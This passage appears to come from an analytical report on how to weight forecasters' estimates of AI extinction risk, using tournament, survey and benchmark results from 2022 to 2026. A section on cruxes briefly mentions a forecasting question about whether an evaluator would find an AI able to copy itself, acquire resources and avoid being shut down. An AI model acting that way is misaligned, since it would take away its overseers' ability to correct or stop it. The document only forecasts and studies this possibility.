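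A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much an error about the speed of AI progress should affect a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. The institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely, arrives by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, while the experts' median rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. So a superforecaster who has underestimated AI progress has reason to raise their estimate about fourfold, but would still be well below the experts. Calibration weighting instead shifts influence from that superforecaster to someone whose higher estimate may rest on beliefs unrelated to the speed of progress.

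### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute published its first accuracy results in September 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Both groups had underestimated AI. The institute reports the probability that each gave to what actually happened on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

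| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

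The experts therefore predicted more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This resembles the invented panel, in which the expert who expected fast change won on one set of questions and lost on the other. The comparison is loose because the tournament's experts came from different fields, so those who knew most about hydrogen were probably not those who knew most about language models.

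Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. This gap was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants were nevertheless less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to its choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A weighting scheme based on these questions would reward people who extrapolate trends and people who habitually predict no change.

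The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups. So consulting many forecasters mattered much more than choosing which kind to consult. By contrast, the classical model with optimised weights typically gives one or two people all the influence.

### Weights from the AI questions

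The experts gave these four AI results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. These averages don't measure calibration, so they aren't a reason to give the experts two and a half times as much weight, even for an organiser who thinks only the AI questions are relevant. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten, and checking this requires the events that didn't happen as well as those that did. Someone who was certain that every dramatic advance would happen would average 100 percent on these four results, but would be wrong about every advance that didn't happen.

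The classical model treats the same figures very differently. Suppose that each percentage in the table is the chance the group gave to a result at least as good as the real one. The experts' figures all lie between 5 and 50 percent, so all four results fall between their median and their 95th percentile. For the superforecasters, three results fall in that bin, and the Olympiad medal, at 2.3 percent, lands beyond the 95th percentile. With bins ordered from lowest to highest, the counts are (0, 0, 4, 0) for the experts and (0, 0, 3, 1) for the superforecasters:

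Experts: 2N·I = 8 × ln(1/0.45) = 6.39, for a calibration score of 0.094

Superforecasters: 2N·I = 8 × [0.75 ln(0.75/0.45) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05)] = 6.28, for a calibration score of 0.099

The superforecasters score slightly higher than the experts, although they gave each of the four results less than half as much probability. The model uses only the bin each answer falls in, and four answers in one bin fit the expected shares about as badly as three in that bin and one in the extreme bin. If the superforecasters had given the MMLU result just under 5 percent instead of 7.2 percent, their score would have dropped to 0.022.

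A Bayesian would instead compare the probabilities that the two groups gave to the whole set of results. Multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by 65 to 1 if the four results were independent. They are not, because most or all of them resulted from rapid improvement in language models. Counting them as a single surprise lowers the ratio to 2.8 to 1. The next table applies both ratios to the median probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2100, treating each group as one forecaster and ignoring any difference in information scores.

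| Basis for the weights | Experts' weight relative to superforecasters' | Pooled chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI results, multiplied as if independent | 65 to 1 | 11.8% |
| Four AI results, counted as one surprise | 2.8 to 1 | 9.4% |
| Four AI results, classical calibration score | 0.96 to 1 | 7.0% |
| The same, with the MMLU figure just under 5% | 4.3 to 1 | 10.1% |
| All 38 questions, with the groups treated as level | 1 to 1 | 7.1% |

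None of these is a serious estimate, because four questions are far too few. The classical model would also score individuals, whose answers vary more than the group figures show. But the pooled risk ranges from 7.0 to 11.8 percent across the rows that use the AI results, which differ only in the scoring rule and one small change to a forecast. Restricting the test to AI therefore does not guarantee that AI experts gain influence, even when they assigned higher probabilities to everything that happened.

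Other evidence suggests that experts have an advantage in forecasting AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasting contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters at first underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. First-year scores would not have revealed the researchers' advantage, because it came from learning faster. Superforecasters may have learned since, so weights based on forecasts from 2022 could penalise them for a mistake they no longer make.

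### Did accurate forecasters see more or less risk?

People who did well on the short-run questions did not tend to agree about the long-run risks. Such agreement would have strengthened the argument for transfer. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates to believe.

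If accuracy and risk estimates really are unrelated, weighting by accuracy will not raise or lower the pooled risk estimate on average across many panels, but it can still move the estimate a long way in any one panel. A scheme that gives nearly all the weight to the best scorer will produce that person's risk estimate, much as if the analyst had picked a panelist at random. Equal weighting or a median would at least reflect the views of the whole panel.

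But the result is also weak evidence that no relationship exists. With 169 participants, chance will often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a real but modest one. A score from at most 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which pulls correlations towards zero. If lasting skill accounted for 30 percent of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.16.

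Combining subjects could also hide relationships between accuracy and estimates of AI risk. People who expect rapid change may have scored well on the AI questions and badly on the questions about hydrogen, carbon capture and unlikely disasters. If those people also give high estimates of AI risk, accuracy on AI would go with higher estimates and accuracy on the other questions with lower ones, and the two relationships could cancel out. An overall correlation near zero is equally consistent with this and with no relationship in any subject. Distinguishing between the two would take results from many more AI questions than the four listed above.

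More AI questions may not separate the worried from the unworried. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If the worried and the unworried make similar short-range forecasts, calibration weighting would give them similar weights. The difference between experts and superforecasters on the four AI results need not contradict this, because many AI experts are not strong believers in AI risk.

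Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they no longer expect results that could embarrass them. If so, the worried participants' extreme long-range forecasts are a sign of less disciplined reasoning. But a risk theorist who sincerely expects an abrupt change late in the forecast period would show the same pattern.

### Rewarding people who predict each other

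Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, so it can be used for questions about 2100, whose outcomes aren't yet known. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it on questions that could be checked against real outcomes. They randomly assigned some forecasters to be scored this way and others to be scored on what actually happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group scored by neither method. This supports using reciprocal scoring for short-run questions, but leaves open whether it improves forecasts about the end of the century.

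In the tournament, better predictors of other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. This was true among both superforecasters and experts. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group on this measure with the group as a whole:

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
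| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

Weights based on this skill would therefore give more influence to the generalists and the least worried AI experts. The pooled estimate of the chance of catastrophe would probably be 2 or 3 percent, well below any figure that the AI results or the full set of 38 questions produced.

Part of the generalists' advantage may come from familiarity with one another's views. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters form a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so they could have scored higher without having any greater insight into the future. The expert figures are also based on five people.

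Participants with unusual opinions don't necessarily lose points under this method, because someone can believe that the risk is 30 percent and correctly predict that most others will say 1 percent. Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk lost points because they expected other people's estimates to be higher than they were. That mistake may indicate poor judgement more generally. But knowing what one's colleagues think is a strange qualification for estimating what AI will do, and it is hardest for people whose views are furthest from the rest, whether or not those views are right.

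### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's next study looked for short-run questions that bear on the long-run risk. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. The institute describes the results in a summary of its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them.

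Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants read background material, held video calls and summarised each other's arguments, and the institute judged that they summarised them well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, though many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. The invented panel uses these final medians as its two risk estimates.

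The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. Most of these would resolve by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely each answer was and what chance of catastrophe they would assign after learning it. A question has a high value of information for someone who expects its answer to change their estimate a lot. The replication files, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, describe a forecaster who puts the risk at 3 percent and thinks there is a 15 percent chance of a cyberattack that causes at least a hundred deaths or injuries by 2030. If she would still put the risk at 3 percent after such an attack, the question has no value of information for her, even if the attack would matter for other reasons.

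One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides regarded this as relevant. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance but would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. Because they thought it so unlikely, the expected rise was less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

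By the institute's measure, resolving one of the top questions would close about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 points for the median pair of participants. The institute points out that if a single question could settle much of the disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less. Several questions together might close more of the gap, but the institute doesn't know how much their answers depend on one another, so it can't simply add up their effects.

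The two groups also differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned participants ranked questions about AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) near the top, while the sceptics prioritised questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be strong cruxes for either side, although they are among the most common subjects of public debate and the easiest to write seed questions about.

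### From cruxes to seed questions

The answer to a crux is evidence about the world, while a seed question is meant to provide evidence about the forecaster. A question about next year's inflation could reveal that someone's ranges are always too narrow, even though inflation has no bearing on AI catastrophe. Short-run questions could therefore still be useful for weighting despite the 5 percent figure. But the figure removes one of the better reasons to expect transfer, namely that success on the seeds would show that a forecaster was right about something on which the risk depends. Without that, the case for transfer relies on general forecasting skill, and the tournament found no sign that such skill went with any particular view of the risk.

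An organiser could still choose seed questions that both sides consider relevant, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, but they would need careful drafting. One possible criterion for the self-copying question was breaking into secured private computing clusters. A reader commenting on a copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that this seemed much harder than the other criteria and would take a team of human engineers. If experts have different criteria in mind, their scores partly reflect how they interpreted the question.

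Even well-drafted seed questions would miss much of the disagreement, because a large part of it concerns timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median was 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group). They also gave similar chances, 30 and 40 percent respectively, of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Questions that resolve within a few years cannot test forecasts of how long humans will stay in charge after AI outperforms them at most work.

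Another difference between the groups looks easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute found that concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. It proposes studying whether people who trust these arguments forecast more accurately. An organiser could find questions outside AI on which a long theoretical argument and the historical record give different answers, and check which is right more often.

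Readers of the summary questioned this idea. One wondered whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only about AI, in which case the idea might be special pleading. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so long arguments may come from the position rather than a habit of mind. A third objected that the concerned group itself said survival requires many things to go right, which makes the optimists' argument the long one. A test in other fields could discredit a general preference for theory, but it could not show which side's argument about AI has more steps.

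Direct forecasts of disaster won't soon show which group forecasts better either. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.01 percent. Both groups consider it overwhelmingly likely that 2030 will arrive without one. If it does, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99 percent and the experts 99.65 percent, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

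The institute will be able to score more of the tournament's questions in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions also resolve in 2030. The institute leaves open whether, and how much, people should trust a side's estimate for 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030. Someone who expects AI to displace humans in 2045 and someone who expects it in 2450 can both be right about 2030.

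## Surveys of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

The tournament's participants made their forecasts shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so an organiser choosing seed questions today would probably want newer ones. Several surveys have since asked enthusiasts, prominent experts, superforecasters, members of the public and conference authors how far AI would advance. Enough of the outcomes are now known to give some idea of whose forecasts would have gained weight.

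### The AI Digest survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on what they expected the state of AI to be at the end of 2025. About half of the survey covered benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered real-world effects such as company revenue, dangerous capabilities and public opinion. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to their analysis, the questions help track a particular view of the future, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to serious risks.

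The respondents were volunteers, most of whom had heard about the survey on X or through the newsletter. Of the 73 percent who claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had at most five years of it. Half expected that by 2030 there would be high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10 percent chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

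AI Impacts put similar questions to machine-learning researchers in December 2024. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. About half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. So the AI Digest respondents were more worried than published researchers and expected high-level machine intelligence about 12 years sooner.

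Their median forecasts were good on benchmarks and poor on revenue and public opinion:

| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
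| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where many doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. All three levels rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results, so these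 questions partly tested their views of corporate behaviour.

### How well trend extrapolation worked

The written explanations give some evidence about how trend extrapolators did. On RE-Bench, respondents who relied more on past rates of improvement tended to forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, which included the result. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, Epoch AI suspects that many respondents ignored the trend and argued from how hard the tasks looked. An argument from difficulty also failed on FrontierMath. In May 2025 the analysis's main author expected a score clearly above 50 percent, partly because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level.

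Extrapolation did much worse on revenue. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Tripling that figure yields $14.1 billion. The companies were earning $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, but even tripling that yields only $19.2 billion, which is still $11.2 billion too low. Revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, so even someone extrapolating from current data would have needed a reason to expect growth to accelerate.

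The outdated figure gives the organiser another way to influence the scores, because people who trusted the number in the question started further from the truth than people who looked up a newer one. The resulting difference in scores may reflect diligence, which has some value but is a different skill from judging how fast AI will change.

### Would the scores have separated the respondents?

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014 for the earlier group and 0.059 for those with later dates. This difference was not statistically significant, and individual scores ranged from roughly −6 to 2. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can also disagree about timelines, because some of them think benchmarks measure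 little of what matters.

Epoch AI's analysis doesn't compare accuracy by estimated risk. Three-quarters of respondents put the risk above 10 percent, so such a comparison would have included only about 100 people with lower estimates. The timeline result is the nearest substitute, and it gives no reason to think that weighting by benchmark accuracy would have favoured worried or unworried respondents.

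Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, and between 111 and 149 people gave valid ranges on each question. The ranges contained the result 81 percent of the time across the five benchmarks, but 65 percent of the time for revenue and public concern together. The benchmark result compares well with older classical-model studies, in which most experts scored badly. But the people who gave ranges may have been more careful than those who didn't, and a good group average can include many individuals whose ranges were too wide or too narrow.

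Respondents to another survey were much more overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for 90 percent ranges on questions about AI. One question was how well the best AI system would place in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell within more than half of them. The classical model would give most of these readers low scores, including many who were right about the direction of progress.

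Calibration weighting would have had trouble ranking the AI Digest respondents. Suppose someone gave the median forecast on all seven questions in the table, with 80 percent ranges wide enough to contain every result. Two results fall below their medians and five above. With expected shares of 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent, the bins hold (0, 2, 5, 0) and the calibration score is 0.22. If the same person's range had missed the revenue figure, the bins would hold (0, 2, 4, 1) and the score would rise to 0.53. The score rises because a perfectly calibrated person would have an average of 1.4 of seven answers fall outside their 80 percent ranges, so this person would gain by missing the largest surprise in the survey. Hanea and Nane warn against comparing two scores above 0.05, but the weighting formula would still give the respondent who missed the revenue figure more than twice the influence of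 the one who didn't.

People's accuracy also depended on when they answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent too low before the announcement and around 10 percent too high afterwards. An organiser would need to score the two groups separately, or early respondents would be given less weight for having answered before the news.

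Some of the results are uncertain too. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3 percent and later revised it to 72.6 percent, so a forecaster whose range ended at 70 percent was right under the first figure but wrong under the second. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a more carefully chosen group in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute sought prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It also surveys members of the public and 60 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His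 AI Progress Forecasts*).

Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys, and the small differences between them were rarely significant. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, but where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. Individuals disagreed much more than these groups did. Differences between experts accounted for 51 percent of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Calibration weighting could therefore change the panel's forecast a great deal by favouring some individuals, without shifting much influence between professions.

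Most of the panel's questions are still open, but AI has already passed several of the forecasts. Benjamin Todd (2026), a panel member who writes about AI, collects some of the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
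| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

On FrontierMath, the experts were closer than the public, but AI passed their forecast for 2030 four years early. Only 23 percent of them had expected a score of 90 percent or more by then. An organiser could give these people more weight, but they would be the ones who forecast the fastest progress, and one year of rapid progress is not enough to tell whether they understood something or just expect faster progress in everything.

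Reports of the LiveCodeBench Pro result conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of the problems from the third quarter of 2025, while Todd gives 53 percent for the end of that year. The set of problems changes over time, so the figures probably refer to different sets. The lower figure is safer for scoring, because the institute wrote the question and has said it will resolve at 33 percent or more. Both figures are more than twice the experts' median for 2026, and the lower one already equals their median for 2030.

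The difference could still matter for anyone whose range ended between 33 and 53 percent. The test is also very small. A reader of the institute's post counted 15 problems, five of them solved by GPT-5.2, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. When the institute wrote the question, the four best models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. Compared with those three, GPT-5.2's five are a smaller gain than the jump in the top score suggests.

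The question about task length comes from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public for the end of 2026 are within half an hour of one another, so this question would do little to distinguish between them. On a related question, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time soonest, with a median of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

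This survey was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when it opened, but on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered in the last few days could have known that the record had doubled, just as late respondents to the AI Digest survey could have known about o3.

Superforecasters also changed their minds more than experts did. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups more than halved in nine months, so weights based on the 2025 answers would already be out of date.

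### Accurate members of the public

Murphy and colleagues also split the public into more and less accurate forecasters, based on other studies, to check whether careless or confused respondents explained why the public expected slower progress than the experts. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other.

This result resembles the tournament's finding that short-run accuracy was only weakly related to estimates of long-run risk, but it concerns expectations about AI progress and covers a group with a much wider range of skill. If general forecasting skill led people towards one view of AI, the difference should be easiest to see between the best and worst forecasters among the public. The lack of a difference suggests that weighting the public by general accuracy would not consistently raise or lower the combined forecast. The accurate members may have known too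 little about AI for their skill to help.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether the average panelist would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. This question would be a poor choice for scoring anybody, because the answer will depend on the panelists' own opinions. Commenters on the institute's announcement objected to how it had reported the responses, since respondents were predicting other people's judgements, and the institute revised its report.

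### Machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts fielded the latest survey in its series on machine-learning researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at such venues. The engineers who know most about unreleased systems may therefore be largely missing from the group's record.

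The median date that researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. People who had fully allowed for likely progress would revise their dates in both directions, so repeated moves towards earlier dates suggest that the first dates were too late. But each survey reached different people, and the forecasts cannot be scored for years.

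The answers also depend heavily on wording, as they did in 2016. The researchers' median date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than their median for every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a larger gap in the 2023 survey, where respondents gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An organiser who used one of these questions as a target could change the panel's answer more by rewording the question than by reweighting the experts.

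Their estimates of risk also varied widely. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similar loss of power, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean estimate was 18 percent. A quarter of respondents said at least 25 percent, while about half said less than 10 percent.

According to Todd, the researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven when the researchers answered. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. If the proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

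No independent body had validated the proof by late October 2026, and Todd says validation could take several years. An organiser should leave the question out of the scoring until validation is complete. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. This also suggests that the researchers' date was much too late, although most of those problems are less important than the one they were asked about.

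The panel's experts came closer in 2025, when their median gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Their question was easier to satisfy because it counted assistance, and they answered it after several more months of progress. A quarter put the chance above 81 percent and another quarter below 30 percent, so an eventual ruling on the proof would sharply separate individual experts.

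Engineers have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the forecasts about right overall. By the time of that review, AI could write school essays, but it still could not fold laundry or play Angry Birds as well as people. However, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most researchers, according to a post co-written by the journalist Kelsey Piper. The engineers' accuracy therefore depends on whether the test includes robots and games or only language models.

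Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Such a bias should have made the predicted dates too early, so it does not explain why so many knowledgeable people predicted too late a date for mathematics.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd compares different groups' expectations with about 18 months of actual AI progress. In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He suggests that things company leaders predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. He also notes that AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, came fairly close to what happened.

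This ranking would give most of the weight on a panel scored on capabilities to company leaders and the experts who predicted faster progress. Todd's evidence is useful because it collects forecasts made in advance and includes his own errors. For example, he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it scored 40 percent a year before then. But Todd chose the questions and interpreted them himself, without a common scoring rule for all the groups. The panel's forecasts of task length also don't fit the ranking, because superforecasters matched the experts on one question and predicted faster progress on the other.

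Most of the outcomes also share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters had to judge whether the faster trend would continue. Todd says he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that the new one continued. Anyone who guessed right on this one question would have beaten most people on mathematics, programming, task length and probably revenue. Those four successes are therefore much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than four independent ones would be.

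Company leaders have a much worse record in a different selection of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an unsigned website that grades prominent public predictions. By September 2026, it had settled five predictions and counted four as wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders, who had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, become smarter than any human or join the workforce by dates in 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

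The two assessments differ partly because the website counts a missed deadline as a failure, whereas Todd's summary allows a delay of up to a year. Tetlock faced the same choice when he considered giving credit for near misses, and here it determines whether company leaders look like the best forecasters or among the worst. Five predictions are too few to show which is right, especially since the website selects for the most attention-grabbing ones.

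Company leaders would be awkward panel members in any case. Their public statements rarely include ranges, so the classical model can't score them. The leaders also see unreleased results, as some company engineers do, and help determine their companies' revenue.

### Growth, employment and the choice of questions

Forecasters who expected little change did well on questions about the wider economy. Todd agreed with most of them that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, and it hasn't. The AI Digest respondents, who expected fast progress, overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. A test made up of such questions would favour people who assume that society changes slowly, including many generalists.

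The advantage would be small if most of the panel made the same assumption. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study, led by Ezra Karger, in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. All the groups expected growth to accelerate hardly at all under slow progress and by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points under moderate progress. Under rapid progress, only the AI industry specialists expected growth to exceed 4 percent a year. An organiser would therefore learn little about which group to trust from a year of ordinary growth under slow or moderate progress.

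Rapid progress would provide a better test, because the groups disagree about what would follow it. Their predictions are conditional forecasts of the kind that hedgehogs' defenders wanted, and a study could score them if progress were rapid. The result would bear on one step in many arguments about AI risk, from capable systems to large changes in the world, but it would not settle whether those changes would be catastrophic.

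The choice of statistic also matters for employment. Murphy and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI may already be reducing junior hiring in exposed occupations, though its effect on total employment is small. A question about total employment would favour people who expected no change, while one about young programmers might not. Measurements can also be too imprecise to score forecasts against. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7 percent of work at the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4 percent, but estimates for November 2024 alone ranged from 1.6 to 6.6 percent.

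The surveys divide along much the same lines as the invented panel's two seed sets, with benchmarks and revenue on one side and employment and growth on the other. But the groups' forecasts are much closer together than the invented experts' forecasts, so differences between individuals would often decide the weights. No survey scored every group on all these subjects, so the last column of the table is partly inference.

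| Type of question | Outcome | Who would probably gain weight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores one year ahead | Close to the AI Digest median, apart from Cybench | Trend extrapolators, with early or late timelines |
| Benchmark scores several years ahead | AI passed most forecasts early | Experts over the public, and the fastest individuals in every group |
| Length of task AI can complete | Near the forecasts for the end of 2026 by May | No group clearly |
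| Company revenue | Well above most forecasts | People who expected growth to accelerate, perhaps including company leaders |
| Companies' ratings of dangerous capabilities | Rose, including for biological and chemical weapons | People who expected fast progress and trusted companies to report it |
| Major open mathematics problems | OpenAI's claimed proof awaits validation | Nobody yet; if the proof holds, the few who expected one soon |
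| Physical skills and games, 2016 to about 2022 | Mixed, with forecasts about right overall | Machine-learning engineers |
| Public concern about technology | Barely rose | Generalists and others who expected little change |
| Total employment and economic growth | Little effect so far | Anyone who expected little change, which includes most of every group |

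## The records of individual forecasters who expect severe AI risk

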